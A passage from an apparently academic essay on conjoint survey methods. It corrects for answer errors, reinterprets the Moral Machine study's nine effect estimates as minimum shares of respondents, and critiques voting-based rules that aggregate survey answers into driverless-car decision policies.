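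$$r = (1-\tau)^2 + \tau^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \tau = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2r - 1}}{2}.$$

At the 75% agreement typical of conjoint surveys, $\tau$ is about 0.15. Each wrong answer counts for the wrong side, so the AMCE shrinks:

$$\text{observed AMCE} = (1 - 2\tau) \times \text{true AMCE}.$$

With 75% agreement, the factor $1 - 2\tau$ is 0.71, so a true effect of 6.25 percentage points appears as 4.4. Dividing the estimate by this factor corrects it. The correction makes the estimate larger but doesn't change its sign, so it can't turn an AMCE into a measure of majority preference.

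The observed difference between two groups can have the wrong sign if one group answers less consistently than the other. Suppose youth has a true effect of 0.20 among students, who choose the option they don't prefer 20% of the time, and 0.15 among pensioners, who do so 5% of the time. The observed effects are 0.12 for students and 0.135 for pensioners, so pensioners appear to care more about youth although they care less. Clayton and colleagues applied their correction to 1,870 differences between subgroups in their replications of eight published studies. It enlarged 82% of the differences, reduced 12% and reversed 5%. In one study of climate migration, Republicans had seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting house cleaners, but after the correction Democrats were more opposed.

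Researchers can estimate $\tau$ by repeating the first question at the end of the survey with the left and right profiles switched. For older surveys with no repeated question, Clayton and colleagues measure how often people chose the same side in two questions, track how this rate changes as the number of differing attributes falls from seven, and extend the trend to zero. In all eight replications, the extrapolated rate was close to the rate from an actual repeated question.

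The correction requires errors to be unrelated to preferences, which may not be true of moral dilemmas. Suppose that only 18% of the driverless car population put youth first, which makes the true AMCE slightly negative, at −0.0125. If these people never make mistakes while everyone else gives the wrong answer 15% of the time, the observed AMCE is

$$0.18 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - 0.82 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times 0.7 = +0.018.$$

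Dividing by a single $1 - 2\tau$ for the whole sample would make the incorrect estimate larger. Something similar could well happen in practice, since participants in the kidney study who seemed to use fewer features were also more consistent.

The evidence also conflicts on whether some dilemmas produce more errors than others. Clayton and colleagues tested 48 pairs of news articles, each described by a source and a headline, and found no clear pattern among the pairs that people answered inconsistently. In the kidney study, people answered less consistently when the features split evenly between the two patients. A moral survey should therefore repeat several kinds of dilemma instead of relying on one.

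### Do individual effects predict anything else?

If individual effects measure real preferences, they should predict what people think or do outside the survey. Zhirkov, Neuner and Scholten tested this in *Marginal Component Effects as Measures of Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, presented in 2025. They asked people in Germany and the United States to evaluate imaginary candidates and to report their support for real parties. The individual effects of candidates' issue positions strongly predicted which parties people supported. This was true for both choices and ratings, regardless of how many profiles people saw.

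That is more encouraging than Robinson and Duch's separate regressions, whose estimates had no relationship with ideology. The vaccine survey had attributes with as many as eight levels, which makes separate regressions on 16 profiles especially noisy. Support for the poor may also be less closely tied to ideology than issue positions are to party.

Still, noisy estimates can predict party support across a large sample while getting the direction of many individuals' preferences wrong. Moral surveys also lack an equally good outside check. Hardly anyone has had to choose which pedestrians a car should hit, so researchers would have to compare people's answers with other things they say, such as whether they support a law against programming cars to take age into account.

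### What a moral survey should ask

Researchers can avoid much of this modelling by asking each person more informative questions. Here is a possible design for the driverless car survey.

| Kind of question | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Any two groups that the survey draws | 10 |
| Direct questions about one attribute | One young person against one old person, both crossing with the signal | 3 |
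| Conflicts between attributes | Three old people crossing against the signal, or one young person crossing with it | 4 |
| Repeats of the direct questions and conflicts, with the sides switched | As above | 7 |

The total of 24 tasks is within the 30 that respondents in an earlier study completed with only a limited decline in response quality. The random pairs come first so that the direct questions don't draw attention to particular attributes. The researcher should calculate the usual AMCEs from these ten pairs alone, because the other questions aren't random.

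The direct questions show which way each person leans when everything else is equal, so researchers don't have to infer it from an average. People also answer such questions more consistently than conjoint tasks. When Clayton and colleagues repeated a survey after about a week, respondents gave the same answer to 79.5% of conjoint tasks, compared with between 86.7% and 97.4% of ordinary questions about single issues. But Clayton and colleagues expect ordinary questions to reflect real decisions less well than conjoint tasks do, and some people may be unwilling to say openly that they would sacrifice the old. With a "no preference" option, indifferent people would not have to pick a side at random.

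The conflicts show how strong the preferences are. Three set one attribute against another, and the fourth sets the attribute a person cares about most against the other two combined. Someone who chooses the larger group over a lawful one, and over a young one, but not over a group that is both lawful and young, must be weighing the attributes against each other or making mistakes, because no strict order of priorities produces that pattern. The survey has to build these conflicts from each person's earlier answers, since a dilemma that sets youth against number doesn't create a conflict for someone who would rather spare the old.

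Repeating a question lets researchers correct for mistakes, and asking it more than twice helps to classify individuals. If people answer wrongly 15% of the time, a single answer misclassifies 15% of them, the majority of three answers misclassifies 6%, and the majority of five misclassifies about 3%. Researchers could ask the most important direct question three or five times and drop some of the random pairs.

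Two answers per person are enough to estimate the share of the population in favour. In the population where 70% would spare an old person over an otherwise identical young one, mistakes at this rate would reduce the observed share to about 64%. The researcher could estimate the error rate $\tau$ from the repeated answers, then recover the true share by subtracting $\tau$ from the observed share and dividing by $1 - 2\tau$. With a thousand respondents, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The AMCE for the same population, even if known exactly, is compatible with any share from 10% to 70% favouring the old.

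## The Moral Machine's nine estimates, read again

Of the nine average effects in the Moral Machine study, only the preference for humans over pets is clearly large enough to prove that most respondents lean the same way. The effects of youth and group size are almost exactly at the threshold, and the other six are far below it. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) presented all nine as global preferences and proposed three of them (sparing humans, sparing more lives and sparing the young) as possible building blocks for machine ethics. How much an estimate reveals about people depends on how the survey paired its groups, and the Moral Machine paired them differently from the invented driverless car survey in earlier sections.

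### Thirteen dilemmas per session

The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016. Visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions, or about 17 each. Awad and colleagues based their estimates on 35.2 million of those decisions.

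Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve were split evenly among species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. In each of these twelve, the program built the two groups to contrast on that one attribute. For an age dilemma, it drew one to five pairs, each with an older and a younger person of the same sex, and put all the younger people on one side. For a gender dilemma, it set women against men of the same kind, such as female doctors against male doctors. For a number dilemma, it made two identical groups and then added characters to one of them.

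The program also randomised three structural attributes in every dilemma: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians had a green signal, a red signal or none. In their supplementary methods, Awad and colleagues count about 25.6 million possible dilemmas of this kind, but only 461 distinct pairs of groups for age.

An age dilemma therefore always had two groups of the same size, with the same mix of sexes and no executives or athletes. Nobody had to choose between one child and three old people, except in the random dilemmas. This limits how far the political scientists' critique applies. In the invented survey, a majority's mild view on age had little effect on choices because group size usually determined them. In the Moral Machine's age dilemmas, where size was equal, only the structural attributes could outweigh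 age.

Two of the labels are less precise than they sound. The characters came in three ages, and an ordinary adult counted as the older person when compared with a child and as the younger when compared with an elderly person. The "preference for the young" is therefore a preference for the younger group, averaged over both kinds of comparison. In dilemmas about number, the extra members could be any of the 20 characters, so the group with "more characters" was sometimes the same people with a cat added.

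### From an effect to a share of respondents

Awad and colleagues state that men always faced women in these dilemmas, the old always faced the young, and so on for all six character attributes. This is a mirrored design, so if respondents spare the younger group in a proportion $P$ of contests, they spare the older group in $1-P$. Writing $d$ for the AMCE,

$$d = P - (1-P) = 2P - 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{1+d}{2}.$$

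The AMCE of youth is 0.49, which means that respondents spared the younger group in 74.5% of the dilemmas that set it against an older one. It does not mean that 49% of people, or 49% of decisions, favoured the young.

If the survey had drawn the two groups' ages independently, half of the pairs would have matched on age and the effect would have been about 0.245. Awad and colleagues recognise this. They had recently added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of all the character attributes except number. So anyone who compares these Moral Machine effects with those of an ordinary conjoint survey should halve them first. Even when halved, the effect of youth would be much larger than most published AMCEs.

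The same arithmetic gives a minimum for the number of people who lean each way. Say that a respondent leans towards the young if they would spare the younger group in more than half of the age dilemmas that the survey could generate, and let $p$ be the share of respondents who do. Each of them has an individual effect of at most 1, and everyone else has an individual effect of zero or less. The average cannot exceed $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0$, so

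$$p \geq d.$$

In the Moral Machine, an AMCE above 0.5 guarantees that a majority leans in its direction, but a smaller one does not. This threshold is the earlier bound for independently drawn profiles, with indifferent people allowed, applied to a design that doubles every effect.

Awad and colleagues print only two of the nine values, 0.49 for youth and 0.06 for staying on course, and show the others as bars on a chart. The remaining figures in this table are approximate.

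| Favoured side | AMCE | Contests won | Minimum share of respondents leaning that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | about 0.58 | 79% | 58% |
| More characters over fewer | about 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 74.5% | 49% |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | about 0.35 | 68% | 35% |
| Higher over lower status | about 0.35 | 68% | 35% |
| Fit over large | about 0.15 | 58% | 15% |
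| Women over men | about 0.1 | 55% | 10% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | about 0.1 | 55% | 10% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% | 6% |

At least 58% of respondents, then, lean towards humans over pets. The pets won 21% of their contests, as they would if 58% of respondents always spared the humans and the other 42% paid no attention to species. The 21% therefore doesn't show that a fifth of people value pets more than humans.

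For the weaker effects, a majority could lean the other way. Suppose that 40% of people always spare executives over homeless people, while the other 60% spare the homeless people in 60% of dilemmas. The AMCE of higher status is

$$0.40 \times 1 - 0.60 \times 0.20 = +0.28,$$

although most people lean towards the homeless. How strongly could such a majority lean? If just under half of respondents always favour one side, the rest can choose the other side in up to $1-d$ of contests. With an AMCE of 0.35 for status, about half of all respondents could be sparing the homeless person 65% of the time. With an AMCE of 0.1 for gender, half could be sparing the men 90% of the time. Nothing suggests that they were, but the averages alone don't exclude it.

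The bound weights respondents by the number of decisions they made, and some played many more sessions than others. This seems to matter little, because the effects were similar in direction and size when Awad and colleagues kept only each visitor's first complete session.

### The young, just below the line

The effect of youth has a standard error of 0.0008, so its 95% confidence interval runs only from about 0.488 to 0.492. Collecting millions more decisions wouldn't raise the minimum share above half.

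Still, a population in which most people don't lean towards the young would have to be unusual. About 49% of respondents would have to spare the younger group every time, and almost everyone else would have to be neutral. More than slight support for the old among the others would rule this out. If they spared the older group in 60% of dilemmas, for example, at least 57.5% of respondents would have to lean towards the young to produce an average of 0.49. By the rule above, a majority could lean towards the old only if its members spared the older group less than 51% of the time.

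The age estimate rules out a majority with an appreciable preference for the old, but it doesn't show whether most people favour the young or about half would ignore age.

Leaning towards the young also differs slightly from preferring them when everything else is equal, because in the Moral Machine one group was always in the car's path and the other would die only if the car swerved. Someone who always keeps the car on course has an individual effect of zero for youth, whatever they think about age. Someone who puts the signals first and youth second would spare the younger group whenever there were no signals. Awad and colleagues weighted the answers so that dilemmas without signals made up a third of the total, so this person's effect would be at least 1/3. Someone who puts youth first has an effect of 1. Intensity still matters in a mirrored design, but here it means how youth ranks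 against three features of the situation, not against the whole list of nine.

From the random dilemmas, in which more things vary, Awad and colleagues estimated how the chance of survival changes when another lone character replaces a lone adult. A girl raised it by 0.15, and a cat lowered it by 0.16. The figure for the cat is much smaller than the 0.58 for humans over pets, or even half of that, although both come from the same visitors with the same views about cats. The likely explanation is that a lone character in a random dilemma usually faced a larger group of unrelated characters, so its identity seldom decided the outcome.

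The choice of contrast also affects conclusions about number. Awad and colleagues write that there would be strong public agreement with programming cars to sacrifice the few for the many. But in their number dilemmas, the larger group contained a copy of everyone in the smaller group plus at least one more person. This is the easiest case for saving more lives, and respondents still sacrificed the larger group about a quarter of the time. The estimate doesn't show how many respondents would save three old people instead of one child.

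### Staying on course, passengers and signals

The three structural attributes also take opposite values on the two sides of a dilemma, though two of them do so only in selected dilemmas. In every dilemma, one outcome required the car to stay on course and the other required it to swerve. Passengers never faced other passengers, but pedestrians could face other pedestrians, so Awad and colleagues estimated the effect of being a pedestrian only from dilemmas with passengers on one side, pedestrians on the other and no signals. They estimated the effect of crossing lawfully only from dilemmas in which one group of pedestrians had a green signal and the other had a red one. The formulas for contests won and for the minimum share apply within these subsets as before.

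However, respondents weighed these attributes against very different things. An age dilemma never contained a difference in number or species, so neither could outweigh age. But a difference in signals or in the car's course always came with a difference between the characters, because every dilemma was about one of the six character attributes.

A respondent could have a preference on all six character attributes, choose by who is in each group, and favor staying on course only to break a tie between equally deserving groups. This survey never presents such a tie, so this respondent's individual effect for staying on course is zero. As with the right-handed candidates described earlier, the AMCE could be near zero even if everyone thought that a car should stay on course, all else being equal. The observed value of 0.06 is therefore weak evidence about how many people hold that view, and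 better evidence that it rarely outweighs other considerations.

Awad and colleagues write that the nine effects can be meaningfully compared with one another. They can be compared as summaries of how often each attribute went along with survival in the dilemmas shown, but they don't rank the attributes by moral importance. Lawful crossing and higher status have about the same AMCE, but lawful crossing reached 0.35 in dilemmas where it could compete with a child's life or the difference between a person and a dog, while status competed only with features of the situation. If status and the signals had varied together within dilemmas about species and number, the effect of status would probably have been smaller.

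### Letting people ask for equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to save one group or the other. They couldn't answer that a car should ignore people's age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered by adding that option.

Their main study had 1,174 participants in the United States and 1,178 in Britain, sampled to resemble each country's population in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants answered eight questions about how to program driverless cars, one for each of the Moral Machine's attributes except species. Some, chosen at random, had to pick a side, for example killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally.

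When participants had to pick a side, 87.7% chose to save women over men. When they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. Participants were randomly assigned to one set of answers or the other, so the two groups should have held similar views. Therefore, at least 85% of people would save women if they had to choose, but would prefer the car to ignore sex.

In the Moral Machine, respondents saved the women in only about 55% of the dilemmas that set women against men. The samples and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between this figure and the near-unanimous forced choices is what we would expect if nearly everyone had a slight preference for saving women that other features of a dilemma easily outweighed. The AMCE alone would not show how widespread that preference is. But counting forced choices would suggest near-unanimous support for a policy that almost nobody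 wants, because the survey leaves out the answer most people would give.

According to a later paper that Bigman co-wrote, 77.3% of participants chose equal treatment on age. At least 49% of the Moral Machine's visitors leaned towards the young. If the two groups were similar, at least 26% of people would both lean towards the young in forced choices and prefer a car that ignored age.

In a reply, Awad and colleagues argue that the wording favoured equal treatment, because the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not. They note that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described the third just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this in a second study, in which 843 Americans could say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender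 (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Lawfulness was the exception, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who obeyed the law. But Awad and colleagues are right that wording mattered. On half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study, and on age it fell to 61.1%.

In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two driverless cars should be allowed on the road, rather than asking about each attribute separately. One car decided by features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car would have to act. The other also considered people's age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car.

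Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it in their own answers, and that if millions had done so, the survey would have found no preference on age. That is true of people who did ignore it, but someone can believe that a car should be blind to age and still choose to spare the child when the only other option is to kill the child. Those answers raise the AMCE of youth as much as anyone else's.

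The reply's best evidence comes from a part of the website that did not feature in the original paper. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could use nine sliders to show how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Awad and colleagues report the answers of 585,531 people who moved at least one slider. For humans over pets, more lives, younger lives and lawful pedestrians, answers were clearly skewed, and equality was not the most common one. Equality was the most common answer for women, fitness, pedestrians and inaction. It was also the most common for social status, although the same visitors had tended to save people of higher status in the dilemmas.

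Unlike the dilemmas, the sliders let people choose equal treatment, but on age many didn't. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's own choices. A person who had saved the younger group in both age dilemmas would probably have started well towards the young end, and would have had to drag the slider back to the middle to choose equality. People often adjust too little from a starting point. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at sliders that people had moved. This doesn't remove the problem, as random starting positions would have, because people may still have left those sliders closer to the starting point than they otherwise would have.

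A car that must hit one person or another also can't "treat them equally." Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that most people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should play no part in the decision. Impartiality rules out certain reasons for a choice but doesn't determine whom the car hits, so it needs a further rule, such as staying on course or choosing at random.

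In one study, 102 people answered dilemmas that paired a child with an elderly person, a doctor with a homeless person, and a man with a woman. Each dilemma appeared three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third answer. Participants chose staying on course 76% of the time when it was available, random choice 67% of the time, and alternating between the two kinds of victim 61% of the time. Across the three rules, they chose the impartial answer 90% of the time for gender, 74% for status and 41% for age.

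Across the three wordings, support for ignoring gender falls only slightly, from 98% to 93% to 90%, while support for ignoring age falls from 77% to 61% to 41%. The last figure comes from a small sample, and Paulo and colleagues caution against comparing it directly with the earlier ones. But the pattern suggests that people's views on gender are settled, while their views on age depend on how concretely they have to imagine the alternative. In the last set of age dilemmas, the other 59% of answers all favoured the child over the elderly person. This fits the conclusion that the Moral Machine's visitors were divided between favouring the young and disregarding age, with very few favouring the old.

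In 2017 a German government commission proposed rules for driverless cars that prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. In the original paper, Awad and colleagues say that this clearly clashes with the preference for sparing the young, and they predict a strong backlash if a car sacrifices children. The forced choices can't establish that clash, because they gave respondents no option to disregard personal features, as the German rule requires. The sliders and the 41% figure suggest that many people would object to the rule, but Bigman and Gray's results suggest that many others would support it.

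### Comparing countries and groups

Awad and colleagues also calculated the nine AMCEs separately for 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each, and sorted the countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and strongest in the Southern cluster, which is mostly Latin American.

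Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley's warning that comparisons between groups of respondents can depend on the reference level barely affects these results, because each Moral Machine attribute has only two levels, which are always set against each other. If the AMCE for sparing the young is $d$, the younger group's marginal mean is $(1+d)/2$ and the older group's is $(1-d)/2$, so a country with a larger AMCE always has a larger marginal mean for the young. Switching the reference level reverses the sign of every country's effect, but doesn't change how the countries rank in their preference for the young or the size of the gaps between them.

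The effects for single characters are more sensitive to the choice of reference, since they are all measured against an ordinary adult. If visitors in one country were especially inclined to spare ordinary adults, they would seem to care less about girls, doctors and every other character. Awad and colleagues used only the nine main effects to compare countries, so their clusters avoid this problem.

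A difference between two countries' AMCEs does not measure the difference in how many people hold a view. Suppose that everyone in one country spares the younger group in 70% of dilemmas, while in another country 60% of people always spare them and 40% toss a coin. The AMCE is 0.40 in the first country and 0.60 in the second, yet a larger share of people lean towards the young in the first. Both values are within the range of national estimates for youth, roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

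Differences in how consistently people answer may matter more. Clayton and colleagues showed that careless or confused answers pull every effect towards zero. The Moral Machine relied on small pictures, and Awad and colleagues found larger effects among visitors who had opened the written description of a dilemma. If visitors in some countries found the pictures harder to interpret, all of their preferences would look weaker. The results partly fit this pattern, since the effects of species, number and youth are all larger in more individualistic countries (correlations of 0.47, 0.50 and 0.43). Awad and colleagues attribute the last two to culture, because individualistic societies emphasise the value of each person and collectivist ones emphasise respect for older people. That may well be right, but less random error in individualistic countries would produce the same three correlations.

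Random error can't explain all the differences between countries, though, because it would shrink all the effects together. In countries with a stronger rule of law, the effects of species, number and lawful crossing are larger, but the effect of social status is smaller (a correlation of −0.30). Researchers could have measured the error in each country by repeating questions, but the site drew from so many dilemmas that a visitor would almost never see the same one twice.

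Some of the national estimates are also imprecise. A country with 101 respondents who each made about 17 decisions would supply fewer than 270 answers to age dilemmas. The margin of error on its estimated effect of youth would be about ±0.10, which is half the range between countries. Estimates for the United States and other countries with many respondents don't have this problem.

Before forming the clusters, Awad and colleagues rescaled the attributes so that each varied equally across countries. The effect of staying on course differs by less than 0.1 across countries, while the effect of sparing humans ranges from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Rescaling gives the two attributes the same influence on which countries count as similar. This is reasonable for finding patterns, but it means that a "strong" preference in a cluster is strong only compared with other countries.

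In the full sample, 492,921 people also gave their age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views. None of these six traits reversed the direction of any of the nine effects. Men and women both tended to spare women, for instance, though women did so more. This shows only that the six traits don't separate people who lean one way from people who lean the other, which is a narrower conclusion than Awad and colleagues' claim that individual variations are not essential information for policymakers. If 40% of men and 40% of women always spared executives and the rest leaned mildly towards homeless people, the effect of status would be positive in both groups, and knowing someone's gender wouldn't help predict which way they leaned.

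Such people are hard to identify directly from the data, because a complete session contained only two dilemmas on each character attribute and the average visitor made only a few more than 13 decisions. Estimates of each visitor's view on age would have to draw on other answers, which carries the risks described in the previous section.

### Who answered

Visitors found the website for themselves, so they were not a random sample of any country. About 70% of them were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers shouldn't treat the results as the final word on what societies prefer. They add that their visitors probably resemble the people most likely to buy driverless cars early.

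As a check, Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match census figures on age, gender, income and education. The estimates hardly changed, except for the small effect of being a pedestrian instead of a passenger. This suggests that the sample's imbalance on those four traits did little to distort the other estimates. But reweighting can't correct for differences between people who sought out the website and people of the same age, gender, income and education who didn't.

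The worldwide averages also depend on how many respondents came from each country. One country supplied 448,125 and another 101. Awad and colleagues consider weighting all countries equally, which would count Luxembourg as much as China, or weighting them by population. They regard both options, and leaving the figures unadjusted, as defensible but open to criticism.

Self-selection and aggregation are separate problems, and the standard error of 0.0008 accounts for neither. Even if the visitors had been a perfect random sample of humanity, an AMCE of 0.49 would be compatible with anything from 49% to 100% of people leaning towards the young. If researchers instead learned exactly what each of the 2.3 million visitors thought, they could count those who favour the young but still wouldn't know what people who never visited thought.

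## Turning many people's judgments into one decision rule

Researchers have turned survey answers into a rule for driverless cars by estimating how much weight each respondent gives each attribute, averaging the weights, and choosing the outcome with the highest total. Like an AMCE, the averaged weight depends on both the direction and the size of people's weights. A minority can therefore have too much or too little influence, depending on how researchers scale the weights. Whatever scale they use, the choice to have a car follow an average still needs a justification.

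### One model per voter, then one for everybody

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a rule from 18.3 million Moral Machine answers by 1.3 million people, whom they call voters. They intended it for dilemmas that a car can't avoid and the law doesn't settle. It has four steps:

1. **Collect answers.** Each voter compares pairs of outcomes. A list of 23 numbers, $x$, describes each outcome: how many of each of the 20 characters it involves, how many characters in total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
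2. **Fit a model to each voter.** Voter $i$ has a list of weights, $\beta_i$, and scores an outcome by the weighted sum $\beta_i \cdot x$ plus a random error. The probability that the voter prefers $x$ to another outcome $z$ is then $\Phi(\beta_i \cdot (x - z))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. The researchers choose the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.
3. **Average the weights.** With $N$ voters, the summary model has weights $\bar\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \beta_i$.
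4. **Decide.** In an emergency, the car's software calculates $\bar\beta \cdot x$ for each available outcome and picks the highest.

The third step is there for speed, since a car with a split second to act can't consult a million models.

Voting rules often disagree about who should win. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, on the summary model, any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never hurts an option for gaining support will put the option with the highest average score first or tied for first. The researchers therefore don't need to argue for one of these rules over another. They also prove that, on this model, removing losing options doesn't change the winner under the Borda count, although the Borda count lacks this property in general.

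The proof works because everyone in the summary model shares the same scores and differs only by random error. The third step has already removed the voters' real disagreements. The points that reproduced the five voters' rankings earlier give average weights of +0.8 for being Republican and −0.2 for being male, so the summary model ranks the Republican woman above the Republican man. The theorem guarantees that any reasonable voting rule would also rank her higher, but only for the imaginary voters in the summary model. Three of the five real voters prefer the man, and he would still get 51% of the vote after adding the random errors from step 2.

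Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choice with the Borda winner among the separate voter models in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten, so averaging in the third step changed few results, at least on these dilemmas.

Noothigattu and colleagues couldn't run a similar test of the second step, because nobody knows which outcomes the 1.3 million people would choose. In a simulation with 20 voters and 10 features, models fitted to 30 answers per voter found the right winner among five options 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, this fell to 74.6%. The Moral Machine data have 23 features and about 14 answers per voter, so many of the individual models are probably poor. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out when the models are averaged. They also cite later work that improves the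 models by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution. In a food charity project they cite, many voters answered as many as 100 questions, and the models predicted about 90% of their choices.

### A 40% minority with honest and dishonest voters

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how averaging treats a minority. They model a population of two groups, where everyone within a group has the same weights. They treat each list of weights as an arrow of length 1, so the groups can differ only in direction, and they assume that dilemmas point in every direction equally often. Two people whose arrows are 90 degrees apart then disagree about half of all dilemmas, and two people with opposite arrows disagree about all of them.

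The averaged arrow lies between the two groups' arrows. The closer it is to the majority's, the fewer disputes the minority wins:

$$\text{minority's share of disputes} = \frac{\text{angle between the average and the majority}}{\text{angle between the minority and the majority}}.$$

Suppose there are two attributes, youth and lawful crossing, and 60% of people care only about youth. Their arrow is (1, 0). The other 40% care only about lawful crossing, so their arrow is (0, 1), at 90 degrees to the majority's. The average is

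$$0.6\,(1, 0) + 0.4\,(0, 1) = (0.6,\ 0.4),$$

which is 33.7 degrees from the majority's arrow. The minority wins 33.7/90, or 37.4%, of disputes, slightly less than its 40% share of the population.

Now suppose the minority mainly favours the old, and cares somewhat less about lawful crossing. Its arrow is (−0.87, 0.50), at 150 degrees to the majority's. The average is (0.25, 0.20), which is 38.3 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins only 38.3/150, or 25.5%, of disputes. The groups now have opposite preferences on youth, so most of the minority's weight cancels part of the majority's.

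| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes the 40% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 39.8% |
| 90° | 50% | 37.4% |
| 120° | 67% | 34.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 25.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 11.0% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The more the groups disagree, the further the minority falls below its proportional share. But a proportional share is a demanding standard. If these people voted on each dilemma separately, the 60% would get their way whenever the groups disagreed, so averaging honest answers is better for the minority than majority voting.

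It is no kinder if people misreport their weights. In the 90-degree example, the majority could pretend to dislike lawful crossing and report (0.745, −0.667). The average would become

$$0.6\,(0.745, -0.667) + 0.4\,(0, 1) = (0.447,\ 0),$$

which points exactly where the majority wants. The minority would win nothing, and no other report would help it. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. So if the two groups reach an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. For a 40% minority, an equilibrium exists only if the groups are less than about 138 degrees apart. At 150 degrees, each group would keep having a reason to change its report in response to the other.

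Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group can answer strategically without coordinating, as long as they know the group sizes and the direction of the average. But one visitor among 1.3 million could hardly move the average, and few visitors could have known that researchers would turn their answers into a decision rule. Strategic answers seem more likely in a project like the food charity's, where only a few dozen people vote and all have a stake in the result.

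### Why the minority loses here and wins in an AMCE

In earlier examples, a small but intense minority determined the sign of an AMCE, whereas here a 40% minority gets less than its share. The results differ because the arrows here have a fixed length, which Feffer (2023) explains in a summary of the paper stops any one individual from having undue influence.

If the minority's arrow in the 90-degree example could have length $L$, the average would be $(0.6,\ 0.4L)$.

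| Length of the minority's arrow | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.4% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 59.0% |
| 3 | 70.5% |

The majority outnumbers the minority by 3 to 2, so the minority has as much influence as the majority when its arrow is 1.5 times as long. The same ratio determines the sign of an AMCE. People can only be for or against a single attribute, so its AMCE is like the case in which the groups are 180 degrees apart. Individual effects can differ in size, so the AMCE can have the sign that the minority favors.

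Fixing the length makes people equal overall, but each person can still put most of their weight on one attribute. Among the five voters, voters 1 to 3 have the arrow (2, 1) and voters 4 and 5 have (−1, −2), where the first number is the weight on being Republican and the second is the weight on being male. These arrows are equally long, so rescaling them to length 1 doesn't change who wins any dispute. The two groups' arrows are 143 degrees apart, and by the formula, the minority wins 28% of disputes, well below its 40% share of voters. Yet the minority gets its way on sex, the attribute it weights most heavily. The average weight on being male is negative, so the minority wins every dispute between a man and a woman who are otherwise identical.

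Noothigattu and colleagues average people's weight vectors without first scaling them to the same length. Because their model gives everyone random error of the same size, people who answer more consistently have longer vectors. Someone who chooses their preferred outcome 98% of the time counts about twice as much as someone who does so 84% of the time. A small group with firm views could therefore outweigh a larger group whose answers are less consistent.

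Fourteen answers are also too few to determine the length of a person's arrow. A model with 23 weights can usually fit 14 answers perfectly, and doubling all the weights then makes those answers even more probable. Without some further restriction, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so the length that goes into the average depends on when the software stops. Rescaling every arrow to length 1 would solve this problem, but someone who answered by tossing a coin would then count as much as someone with settled convictions.

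### A rule from 89 people on a Dutch campus

A simpler method is to pool everyone's answers and fit one set of weights, as if one person had given them all. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) did this in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, with 89 people recruited on a university campus, 78% of them students. They excluded two who failed attention checks and analysed choices between outcomes with six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, how much of a full life the victim had lived, the legality of the car's action, and environmental damage.

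The rule has two stages. If one outcome would cause at most a minor injury and the other a serious injury or death, the car takes the less harmful one. Otherwise it adds up weights, using one set for severe dilemmas and another for mild ones.

The participants' choices don't test the first stage, because Gros and colleagues never asked them to choose between a severe outcome and a mild one. The researchers expected physical harm to outweigh everything else in such choices, as it had in a pilot study. All the participants said that a car should always take physical harm into account, but this doesn't show that they would give it absolute priority.

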